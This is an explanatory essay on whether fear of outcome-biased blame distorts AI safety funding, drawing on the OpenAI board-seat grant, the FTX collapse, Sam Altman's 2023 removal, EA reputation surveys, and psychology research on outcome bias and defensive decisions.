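# Fear of Outcome-Biased Blame and Its Effect on AI Safety Strategy

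## What is outcome bias, and which episodes made AI safety funders fear blame?

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could know at the time. In AI safety, the field that works to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, the term comes up in arguments about three episodes: an early grant to OpenAI; the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor; and the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. People who fund or run AI safety work were blamed after each one. Some in the field now say that fear of more blame pushes funders and organisations towards choices that are easy to defend rather than the best ones.

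A couple planning a garden wedding sees a forecast with an 80% chance of rain and moves the party into a hall. The day turns out sunny, and the guests grumble that moving it was silly. Their complaint shows outcome bias, because moving the party was a good decision given the forecast, which was all the couple could go by.

Hindsight bias is a different mistake, in which people believe after an event that it was more predictable than it was. A football fan makes this mistake by thinking before a match that it could go either way, then saying after the defeat that anyone could see it coming. Either bias can occur alone. The fan misremembers the odds without judging anyone's decision, and a wedding guest may remember the 80% correctly and still call the couple foolish. The two tend to occur together in public blame, because a person who failed to foresee a disaster looks negligent once everyone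 believes it was foreseeable. Psychologists have produced both effects in experiments. Results still matter, since a disaster is a good reason to investigate what the people in charge knew, and sometimes they knew a lot.

### The movement and its money

Much of AI safety's funding and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good with given resources. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped found it at Oxford. Its followers give to global health, animal welfare, and work on catastrophes that could wreck civilisation, including those that AI might cause. One early EA idea was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more.

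The largest source of philanthropic money for AI safety in these years was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also advises other donors. According to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*, the grantmaker had directed more than $4 billion by June 2025, across AI and many other fields. A grant that goes wrong can embarrass both Open Philanthropy, which recommended it, and Good Ventures, which paid for it.

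### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant, spread equally over three years, to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than two years old. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Under it, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

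Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI mainly to get a seat on the company's board. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its public explanation of the grant, the staff wrote that they expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money itself. They expected the few leading AI companies to matter a great deal to safety, because researchers would need somewhere to do safety work and a leading lab's support would make that work respectable. They considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fits for this role. They also thought that if AI able to transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence on events than groups working only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

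The staff also expected readers to be surprised by the sum, and explained in part that they were willing to spend a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect. This approach, known in the field as hits-based giving, means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed enough to make up for the rest. After three years, the staff would ask whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether their involvement was tangibly moving it that way. They also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In early 2018, when Elon Musk left the board, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director alongside Altman.

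Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, writing that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy was really giving OpenAI its endorsement in exchange for the seat, since a funder known for worrying about AI risk was now vouching for OpenAI as a safety venture. Whether or not this objection was right, it could not have been outcome-biased, because the grant had not yet had an outcome.

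More people objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI after the company set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took billions from Microsoft, and set off a commercial race with ChatGPT in November 2022. Critics, most of them within or near the AI safety field, blamed Open Philanthropy for giving money and credibility to a company that sped up the technology it was meant to make safer. In the EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one reply called it a misunderstanding to think the grant had created OpenAI, and described Altman's offer at the time as a relaxed invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to refuse. It also credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what a single director changed. Karnofsky acknowledged on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that some people think OpenAI has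 been bad for the world on balance.

### FTX and its Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, often told journalists that he went into finance only to earn to give. By one estimate, his fortune passed $22 billion at its height, and he had promised to give all of it away. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to grant at least $100 million and perhaps as much as $1 billion in its first year. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Of this, $13.9 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million went to Longview, whose advisers included MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead.

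In early November 2022 FTX could not pay customers who wanted their deposits back. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and others told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

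FTX grantees lost money they had planned around, and then the bankruptcy estate asked them to return some of what they had already received. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the two charities of that name, which housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. An EA Forum post on the *FTX Examiner Report* says the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. Its author also knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment. The threat lasted two years, until the deadline for such claims in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* told grantees they should now be safe if the estate had not sued them and they had not agreed to extend the deadline. Apart from any fear of bad press, someone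 who had spent a small grant on rent and food in 2022 had a reason to worry about accepting unusual funding.

Reporters also tied FTX to EA from the first week, since Bankman-Fried had been the movement's best-known donor. MacAskill wrote that he had been deceived by Bankman-Fried, and that he was ashamed if the goodwill around his ideas had helped to launder fraud. He denied that EA itself was at fault, arguing that fraud betrayed its principles. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for most of the remaining work, publicly disagreed. He wrote that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or supplied a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad. Others blamed the movement's leaders for courting cryptocurrency money at all. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed out that MacAskill had earlier cultivated Ben Delo, a founder of the BitMEX exchange,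 whom US prosecutors indicted in 2020.

The most serious accusation was that leaders of the effective altruism movement had known of concerns about Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics. Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* within days of the bankruptcy. In March 2023, TIME published *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*. Its sources said that from 2018 onwards people had told the movement's leaders that Bankman-Fried was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, and that the leaders played this down and took his money. TIME named Beckstead and Karnofsky among those warned.

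Hindsight can easily distort judgments of how much people could have predicted from those warnings. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee noted that the staff who quit in 2018 left before FTX existed, so they could not have known first-hand about the improper dealings between the two firms. They did know about Bankman-Fried's character. In the comments under the resignation letter, one person recalled that almost all the EA leaders he had consulted told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people do, but that none of them expected large-scale fraud.

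### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. Their statement gave one reason, that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, and no examples. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

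Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded her research centre at Georgetown University, and McCauley had served on a board of Effective Ventures. Investors and reporters focused on these links. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested early in OpenAI, wrote in *The Information* that the directors' misapplied faith in effective altruism could have delayed the benefits of AI for the whole world. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed the affair to a Silicon Valley quarrel over effective altruism. Khosla and the *Journal* both accused people worried about AI doom of almost destroying a company worth tens of billions of dollars and barely explaining why.

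The directors' own account was less ideological. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and that its members had stopped believing him. The law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that a loss of trust had caused it, not worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Even so, the dismissal remained associated with EA. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polls Americans about the movement, counts OpenAI as an "EA-related" organisation, partly because press reports said that some of its directors had acted on EA principles.

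### What surveys measured of the damage

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, from December 2022, is the best early evidence on the movement's own members. The researchers worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add questions about FTX to their annual survey of the EA community, and 1,312 people answered them. On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. About 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were now less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. While 58% had concerns about EA's central organisations, 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles.

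So members doubted the leaders more than the ideas, a pattern one would expect to frighten leaders. The results are limited because respondents had to recall their earlier satisfaction, people who had left in disgust were unlikely to respond, and the survey closed before TIME's investigation appeared. The same researchers ran a second survey in December 2023 and January 2024, just weeks after Altman's return. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 they had measured soon after the collapse, and 31% of the 398 respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason and 4% named the OpenAI affair.

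Members' engagement fell more than their stated support. The newsletter of the Centre for Effective Altruism gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges at Giving What We Can, whose members promise a share of their income to charity, were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. It is hard to say how much of this decline came from reputational damage, because FTX had also been paying for much of EA's outreach, and losing that money would have reduced recruitment too.

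Hardly anyone outside the movement noticed. The EA Forum post *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes an October 2023 poll in which about 16% of US adults claimed to know of effective altruism. After checks on whether they could say what it was, the figure dropped to 3%, or 1% on the strictest test, roughly the same as before FTX failed. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of 4,890 US adults, found that 51% of those who clearly knew of EA viewed it favourably and 38% unfavourably. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities ran another survey of about 5,600 people and found that 65–70% of those who knew of EA viewed it favourably, depending on how strict the test was. People who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who had not. That gap suggests FTX did lasting harm to EA's reputation among people who knew of both. However, 1% of 5,600 people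 is 56, so averages for this group rest on very few answers, and people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in many ways.

Neither kind of survey reports separately on officials, staff at AI companies, and other rich donors, whose opinions an AI safety funder has most reason to worry about. If FTX or the OpenAI affair did serious reputational harm among these groups, a poll of the general public would not show it.

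### The claim about fear

These episodes could make a funder fear for both the work and their own reputation. A scandal can harm the mission by driving away a project's staff and donors and ending its access to government. It can also harm the funder, who could be the next person a magazine names. A funder makes a defensive choice when they pick an option they think is second-best for the mission because it protects them from blame. Rejecting a risky grant because a scandal would set back the field is not defensive in this sense, even though the applicant is turned down either way.

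The strong form of the claim is that fear of blame now drives strategy, so that funders and organisations decide what to support, and whether to work with AI companies, mainly by asking what they could defend afterwards. If so, money should have moved towards legible projects, which outsiders can easily understand and approve without knowing the details, and towards low-variance projects, which rarely end in great success or disaster. This should have happened even where funders privately favoured something else, and ordinary explanations, such as a smaller budget or a changed view of AI, should fail to account for most of the shift.

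The weak form of the claim is that fear of blame biases some choices. It decides close calls or keeps a few unusual applicants from being considered, while budgets and honest beliefs about what works determine the rest. A few cases of someone rejecting the option they rated higher because they feared blame would be enough to establish this claim.

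## How does being judged by results lead people to choose worse options?

A funder has reason to fear unfair blame only if people really judge decisions by their outcomes. Psychologists have tested this by telling volunteers about a decision and its outcome, then asking whether the decision was a good one. Other researchers have asked managers and doctors how often they protect themselves by choosing an option they consider second-best. The participants in these studies were students, online volunteers, civil servants and doctors, not grantmakers, so applying the findings to AI safety funders means arguing by analogy.

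### Do people judge decisions by their results?

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to give up work he enjoyed. A bypass operation would end the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who had the operation died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read elsewhere in the list that the man had died.

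A bad result can be fair evidence against a decision-maker when outsiders cannot see what he knew. Baron and Hershey ruled out this explanation by giving the students every relevant fact the doctor had, including the 8%. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had repeated an earlier answer from memory, so the true effect may be larger.

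The researchers then asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had rated successes higher than failures. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points. Eight people is very few, but a later experiment with 29 students gave a similar result.

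Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant read only one version, just as a newspaper reader usually hears of one decision and one result. To continue, participants had to state correctly who made the decision, what the death rate was and how the operation went.

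Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. In a version where the patient decided for himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 1.10 for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large.

Participants rated the doctor and the patient about the same when things went well, but judged the doctor more harshly when things went badly. One scenario is not enough to establish why. But if people are less forgiving of someone who takes a risk on another person's behalf, that is bad for foundation staff, who risk a donor's money and a field's reputation.

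Aiyer and colleagues also found an effect of d = 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. This estimate is less reliable than the others because the group had only 44 people, and the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most participants held the opposite view. When asked on a five-point scale whether one should take the outcome into account, they gave an average answer above 4 in every version of the story. They answered this after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings. Even so, a funder may not persuade such people by explaining that the odds were good, since they think the result should matter.

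In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions so that researchers could build and test AI imitations of individual people. They included the heart case, but changed the odds along with the result. Participants who read that the operation succeeded were told it kills 8% of patients, while those who read that the patient died were told it kills 2%.

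The doctor who accepted a 2% risk made the better decision, because the benefits were the same in both versions. But participants gave him an average rating of 0.88 and gave 1.66 to the doctor who accepted an 8% risk and was lucky. When the same people reread their versions about a month later, the averages were 1.04 and 1.64. They did not know they were favoring the riskier choice, because each saw only one death rate and few people can say offhand whether 2% is low for heart surgery. The gap is a poor measure of the size of outcome bias, because the risk and the result both differed between versions. If participants gave the first doctor any credit for the lower risk, the bias must be bigger than the gap.

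### What does a bad result cost the person who decided?

Baron and Hershey also tested whether a bad result makes people trust a decision-maker less in future, since a low rating from a stranger on a questionnaire is not much to fear. In one experiment, they asked 29 students to predict a doctor's competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if future patients would use the prediction to choose a physician. They made clear that hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the doctor did not control which staff did. The outcome should therefore not have affected the predictions, but students still predicted slightly more competence after good outcomes, by 3.4 points on average, even with everyone who thought outcomes were relevant excluded.

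Another experiment tested whether people would let someone else decide for them. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black. The other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. After hearing how the classmate's two choices had gone, the students said how much they would need to be paid, or would pay, to let the classmate choose again.

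In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The losing classmate had made the better choices, because drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to suspect that it holds many black cards and to switch. The winner had switched away from a deck that had just produced a red card. Students became less willing to let the better decision-maker choose because of bad luck, and a foundation's programme officer could reasonably worry about losing authority in the same way.

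The students' comments suggest some reasons for the bias. A few seemed to treat luck as a lasting trait. One of them wrote that a good outcome shows the doctor has good luck with his decisions. Others relied on the rule that bad results come from bad decisions, which works often enough in daily life that people also apply it where it fails. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death also draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some support for this when a doctor made the decision but none when the patient did, and they could not explain the difference.

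Judges can also judge a cautious choice more harshly if they learn that the risky one would have paid off. In another experiment, students rated a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, knowing that he would learn the gamble's outcome whichever he chose. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

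Baron and Hershey could test this only with money, because in medicine people usually don't know what would have happened to the patient under the other option. Grantmaking is closer to medicine. A project that never gets funding produces no visible result, so critics usually see the bad grants a funder made and miss the good ones it refused. There are exceptions, as when another donor backs the rejected project and it succeeds, but refusing is still the safer choice for the funder.

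The students in these experiments had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had. Critics of a real funder have to reconstruct it afterwards, when they are subject to hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to people who did not. Baron and Hershey expected hindsight bias and outcome bias to distort judgments more together than either would alone. However, the average reader in these experiments did not condemn the unlucky doctor. In the two larger samples, the average rating after a failure stayed above zero, so people still leaned towards calling the decision correct.

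### How often do people protect themselves?

Outcome bias can distort a funder's choices only if the funder changes them to avoid blame. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), short for "cover your ass", surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. In its example of a defensive decision, a manager who has already made up his mind hires consultants so that he can blame them if the plan fails.

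The researchers asked managers how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average answer was 2.5. About 80% of managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions did. The answers were similar at every level of the hierarchy.

These numbers are rough estimates. They are managers' own reports, and people may hide or forget decisions that embarrass them. Each manager was also asked to forward the invitation to the next level down, so those who feared what their subordinates might reveal could fail to pass it on. The researchers estimate that it reached between about 1,500 and 2,700 of the organisation's roughly 20,000 managers. Artinger and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably higher. However, their question may have inflated the reported rate. It began with a statement that such decisions are frequent,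 and managers could count a decision in which self-protection played only a small part because it used the word "component".

More importantly, many of these decisions had little to do with blame for a bad result. The researchers also asked for examples and received 298 that fitted the topic. In 35% of them the manager was avoiding a conflict, in 19% giving in to pressure from superiors, and in 13% short of staff or other resources. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team despite being fairly sure that this would harm the service, because moving him meant a confrontation. Parts of the service had stalled for 16 months as a result. The manager made a bad choice for personal comfort, but nobody was going to blame them for an unlucky outcome. The share of important decisions that people distort out of fear of outcome-biased blame must therefore be well below a quarter, even if managers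 answered honestly.

Managers in the survey also reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated an error as something to learn from, and more when colleagues looked for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate, at −0.31, and the survey cannot show which causes which. For example, a manager who often acts defensively may also describe the team as hostile.

About a third of the managers said that the elected local government directly influenced their work. Several blamed politics for defensive decisions, but this group reported no more such decisions than the other managers did. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some were using politics as a scapegoat. If the same is true of foundations, a programme officer's worries about colleagues and superiors may matter more than worries about press coverage.

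### What can funders learn from defensive medicine?

Doctors have studied their own defensive choices for longer than managers have. These choices take two forms. A doctor may add procedures, such as a scan she thinks is unnecessary, so that nobody can later accuse her of failing to check. Or she may avoid risk to herself by turning away patients who are likely to do badly or giving up operations that often go wrong.

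*Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 93% of 824 US physicians said they practised defensive medicine. It also cites an estimate that unnecessary tests and procedures ordered for fear of lawsuits cost about $46 billion a year, or 2–3% of US health spending. The 93% includes every doctor who reported doing this at all, so it doesn't show how often they do it.

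In *Defensive medicine in Danish general practice*, Andersen, Hvidt and colleagues (2021) had 26 family doctors log their consultations as they happened, for three to five working days. The doctors recorded a defensive action in 210 of 1,749 consultations (12%), and described only about a fifth of these as moderately or highly defensive.

Doctors gave worry about a complaint as a reason in only 4% of the defensive consultations, or about one in 200 of all consultations. They far more often cited influence from the patient (37%) or concern about overlooking a severe disease (32%). Denmark largely compensates patients without having to find a doctor at fault, so its doctors have less to fear than American ones. The researchers also defined defensive medicine broadly, as any action without a sound professional basis that a doctor takes under demands or pressure. Only 26 of the 785 invited doctors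 took part, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to volunteer. Still, the Danish log is a good reason not to attribute every unnecessary precaution to fear of blame.

The Danish doctors recorded extra tests, referrals, prescriptions and similar actions. Their logs of consultations would not have included patients they had managed to avoid. A foundation can likewise add legal reviews and reporting requirements that it privately thinks are a waste, and grantees will notice these because they have to fill in the forms. It can also decline an unusual applicant, who may never learn why. The claim about AI safety funding is mostly about this kind of avoidance, which is harder to count than added requirements.

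### Why is a defensive choice not the same as risk aversion?

A risk-averse person accepts a lower average result in exchange for a narrower range of results, as most people do with their savings. A funder could do the same entirely for the sake of the mission, not to protect itself. For instance, it might think that one disaster could cripple a small field and that no success of equal size could make up for it.

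Someone who chooses defensively lowers the risk to himself, which can raise the risk to the organisation. Marx-Fleck and colleagues give the example of financial analysts before the 2008 crash. Quite a few understood that their firms held toxic assets and that selling would help. But an analyst who sold while everyone else was buying would have looked foolish if prices had kept rising, so these analysts followed the crowd, which left their employers more exposed.

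A foundation could do the same. Suppose its director privately thinks a popular organisation is badly run and likely to collapse, but every other donor in the field supports it. If she funds it and it fails, she shares the embarrassment with a dozen others. If she declines and it thrives, she has to explain why she missed it. A grant made to avoid that blame is both reckless and defensive. A funder who moves into safe, conventional projects, on the other hand, may honestly believe that they work. Counting a funder's cautious grants is therefore not enough to identify defensive choices.

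Doing what most people would do protects decision-makers from blame less than one might hope. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether most people would have gone ahead with the heart operation. Those who had read that it succeeded were more inclined to say yes, averaging 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for those who had read that it failed. After a failure, people are slightly less willing to believe that anyone would have done the same, though most still accept it.

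### How can fear of blame make a worse grant look better?

Suppose a funder can make only one of two grants, and measures their results in units of benefit to the mission. Grant R has a 20% chance of a great success worth 100, a 75% chance of achieving nothing, and a 5% chance of a scandal that does 40 units of harm. Its expected value to the mission, meaning the average result over many such grants, is 0.20 × 100 − 0.05 × 40 = 18. Grant S has a 90% chance of a modest success worth 10 and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 9, half that of R.

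Now suppose the funder also suffers privately when a grant goes badly. If the grant simply achieves nothing, the embarrassment feels as bad as losing 8 units. A scandal feels as bad as losing 100 units, on top of the harm it does to the mission. These private losses change the result of the funder's calculation.

| | Grant R | Grant S |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value to the mission | 18 | 9 |
| Expected private cost of plain failure | 0.75 × 8 = 6 | 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 |
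| Expected private cost of scandal | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0 |
| What the grant is worth to the funder | 7 | 8.2 |

The funder picks S because R carries much more personal risk, and half of the expected benefit is lost. Nobody has lied or miscalculated, and the funder may care a great deal about the mission.

In this example, the ordinary embarrassment of plain failures takes 6 units from R, slightly more than the 5 taken by fear of scandal. If plain failures carried no penalty, the penalty for a scandal would have to exceed 180 before S looked better. With a penalty of 8 for each plain failure, it only has to exceed 76. A funder could therefore drift towards safe grants without greatly fearing scandal, because repeatedly explaining why projects came to nothing is tiresome.

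Credit also affects the choice. If the funder gained more than 6 units of private satisfaction from each great success, and nothing extra from modest ones, they would choose R again. In practice, most of the praise for a successful project goes to the people who ran it, while critics may still ask who paid for a failed one. The example shows only that blame can reverse a choice. How often it does depends on how much funders personally lose from blame and gain from credit, and nobody has measured this for AI safety funders.

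Hits-based giving depends on grants like R, and a hits-based funder judges itself by the total its grants achieve. If it makes ten independent grants like R, the expected total is 180, compared with 90 for ten grants like S. There is an 89% chance of at least one great success, and about a 62% chance that the ten R grants together achieve more than 100, the most that ten S grants could achieve.

There is also a 40% chance of at least one scandal. Each grant has a 95% chance of avoiding one, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. After twenty grants, the chance of at least one scandal is 64%. Each grant was the right choice when the funder made it, including any that led to a scandal. A hits-based funder who never has a scandal over a long career has either been lucky or turned down good projects.

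Critics rarely look at the total, however. They ask why anyone approved the grant that went wrong, even though it had looked just like the other nine. The total does give outsiders some way to check the funder's judgment. If the 5% estimate was right, three or more scandals in ten grants should happen only about 1% of the time, so a funder with that record probably underestimated the danger.

The arithmetic also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. Grantees who rely on the same donor or belong to the same circle of friends can all get into trouble at once, as FTX's grantees did. This correlation lowers the chance of at least one scandal but raises the chance of several together.

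### When does a choice count as defensive?

A choice counts as defensive only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The decider thought that the rejected option was better for the mission.
2. The decider rejected it in order to avoid blame.
3. The blame would have followed the result, whatever the quality of the decision.

The funder that chose grant S meets all three conditions. It knew that R was worth 18 to the mission and S only 9, it turned R down because of the potential harm to itself, and it expected critics to attack it if R led to a scandal, even though the odds justified funding R.

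The condition about the mission rules out honest disagreement. A funder who thinks a risky project is a bad idea is not being defensive by refusing it, even if outsiders think the project was brilliant and the refusal happened to spare the funder some trouble. The condition about motive rules out the many other reasons for taking a second-best option. The German manager who kept a harmful colleague knew what was best for the service but wanted to avoid a confrontation. A small charity that declines money from an unusual donor because a bankruptcy court might one day demand it back is worried about its finances.

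The condition about results is needed because fear of blame is often healthy. Suppose a programme officer wants to fund a friend's project without disclosing the friendship, because she is sure the project is excellent and the paperwork would delay it. But she discloses it because she fears what people would say if they found out. Her fear corrects a mistake, since people would be right to criticise her for hiding the friendship even if the project went well. A funder has a problem with outcome bias only when it would face blame for a sound decision.

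The harm that bad publicity does to the mission is easy to confuse with blame. In the example, the scandal does 40 units of harm. Suppose that this figure covers only the project itself, and that the scandal would also drive donors away from other safety groups and lead officials to stop taking their calls. If that adds 200 units of harm, grant R has an expected value of 0.20 × 100 − 0.05 × 240 = 8. Grant S, at 9, is now slightly better for the mission, so a funder who picks it is choosing the better grant. With these odds, S is better than R once the total harm from a scandal passes 220.

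Such costs can be real. Many EA members lost trust in the movement's leaders after FTX collapsed, and a movement whose members distrust its leaders is less able to do its work. A funder who ignored that harm in order to seem brave would clearly be wrong, because it damages the mission no matter who made the decision. But the calculation shouldn't include the programme officer's own shame or the damage to her career.

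A nervous funder can inflate its estimate of the harm a scandal would do to its mission until the safe grant looks better, perhaps without noticing. It can test its reasoning by asking whether it would be glad to see another donor make the risky grant. If the funder believes that a scandal would hurt the whole field, it should hope that nobody makes the grant, so relief at another donor making it probably means that the funder is worried about its own reputation.

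The test works less well for a donor as dominant as Good Ventures. A scandal around the largest funder in a field may do more harm than the same scandal around an obscure funder, because journalists and officials treat the largest funder as speaking for the whole field. So such a donor could want someone else to make the grant purely for the sake of the mission.

Outsiders can usually see what a funder paid for, and sometimes what it stopped paying for, but they cannot see how it ranked the options or what it feared. A change in its grants is therefore weak evidence that it chose defensively. An admission from the funder that it turned down work it rated more highly than what it funded, along with its reason for doing so, would be much stronger evidence.

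## What did Good Ventures stop funding, and was fear of blame the reason?

In June 2024, after Good Ventures stopped funding several causes for which Open Philanthropy had been recommending grants, Dustin Moskovitz spent hours on the EA Forum explaining the decision to people who disliked it. His most persistent critic was Oliver Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the forum LessWrong and lost its funding from Open Philanthropy. Habryka says that Moskovitz had become too worried about his reputation, an explanation Moskovitz called too narrow.

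Two earlier decisions are easy to mistake for effects of the same worry: a freeze on new grants after FTX collapsed and the sale of a manor house.

### Why did Open Philanthropy pause its grants in November 2022?

Within days of FTX's failure, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, meaning projects that aim to protect humanity's long-run future. The pause covered AI risk, pandemic preparedness and efforts to expand the EA community. Staff expected it to last about a month. They honoured existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones.

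The stated reason was a shortage of money. Open Philanthropy might now have to consider many organisations that the FTX Future Fund had been paying, so it would have more applicants and could accept fewer of them. It also had less to give, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. None of its money was invested in FTX.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, later published figures that support this explanation. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024), he wrote that available assets fell by about half during 2022 and then regained about half of the loss. Staff had also expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars in the long run, and its collapse more than halved their forecast of future funding for work on global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

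Berger explained why this made catastrophic risks a better use of the next dollar. Where staff lack clear data, they assume that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. Under that assumption, halving a field's total funding doubles the good an extra dollar does. This also justifies a higher bar for grants, because a donor who can find excellent projects short of money has less reason to pay for mediocre ones. One reader of the November announcement urged Open Philanthropy to spend much more over the following year.

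Open Philanthropy lifted the pause early in 2023 and began hiring people to make more grants on catastrophic risks. A funder trying to distance itself from the scandal would have made fewer grants in this field, where the Future Fund had been most active. Berger wrote that he wanted to avoid the rashness and wastefulness of the "FTX era", and that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar accordingly. But this could reflect a dislike of waste rather than fear of blame.

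### Did embarrassment force the sale of Wytham Abbey?

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, embarrassed Open Philanthropy more directly. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling £17,324,697, about $23.2 million, for Effective Ventures to buy, renovate and run the house as a conference venue. The parties agreed at the outset to assess whether the venue was cost-effective and sell it if it was not. Effective Ventures bought the house in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed. Newspapers and forum users mocked it as a castle for effective altruists, and in early 2024 Open Philanthropy asked Effective Ventures to sell.

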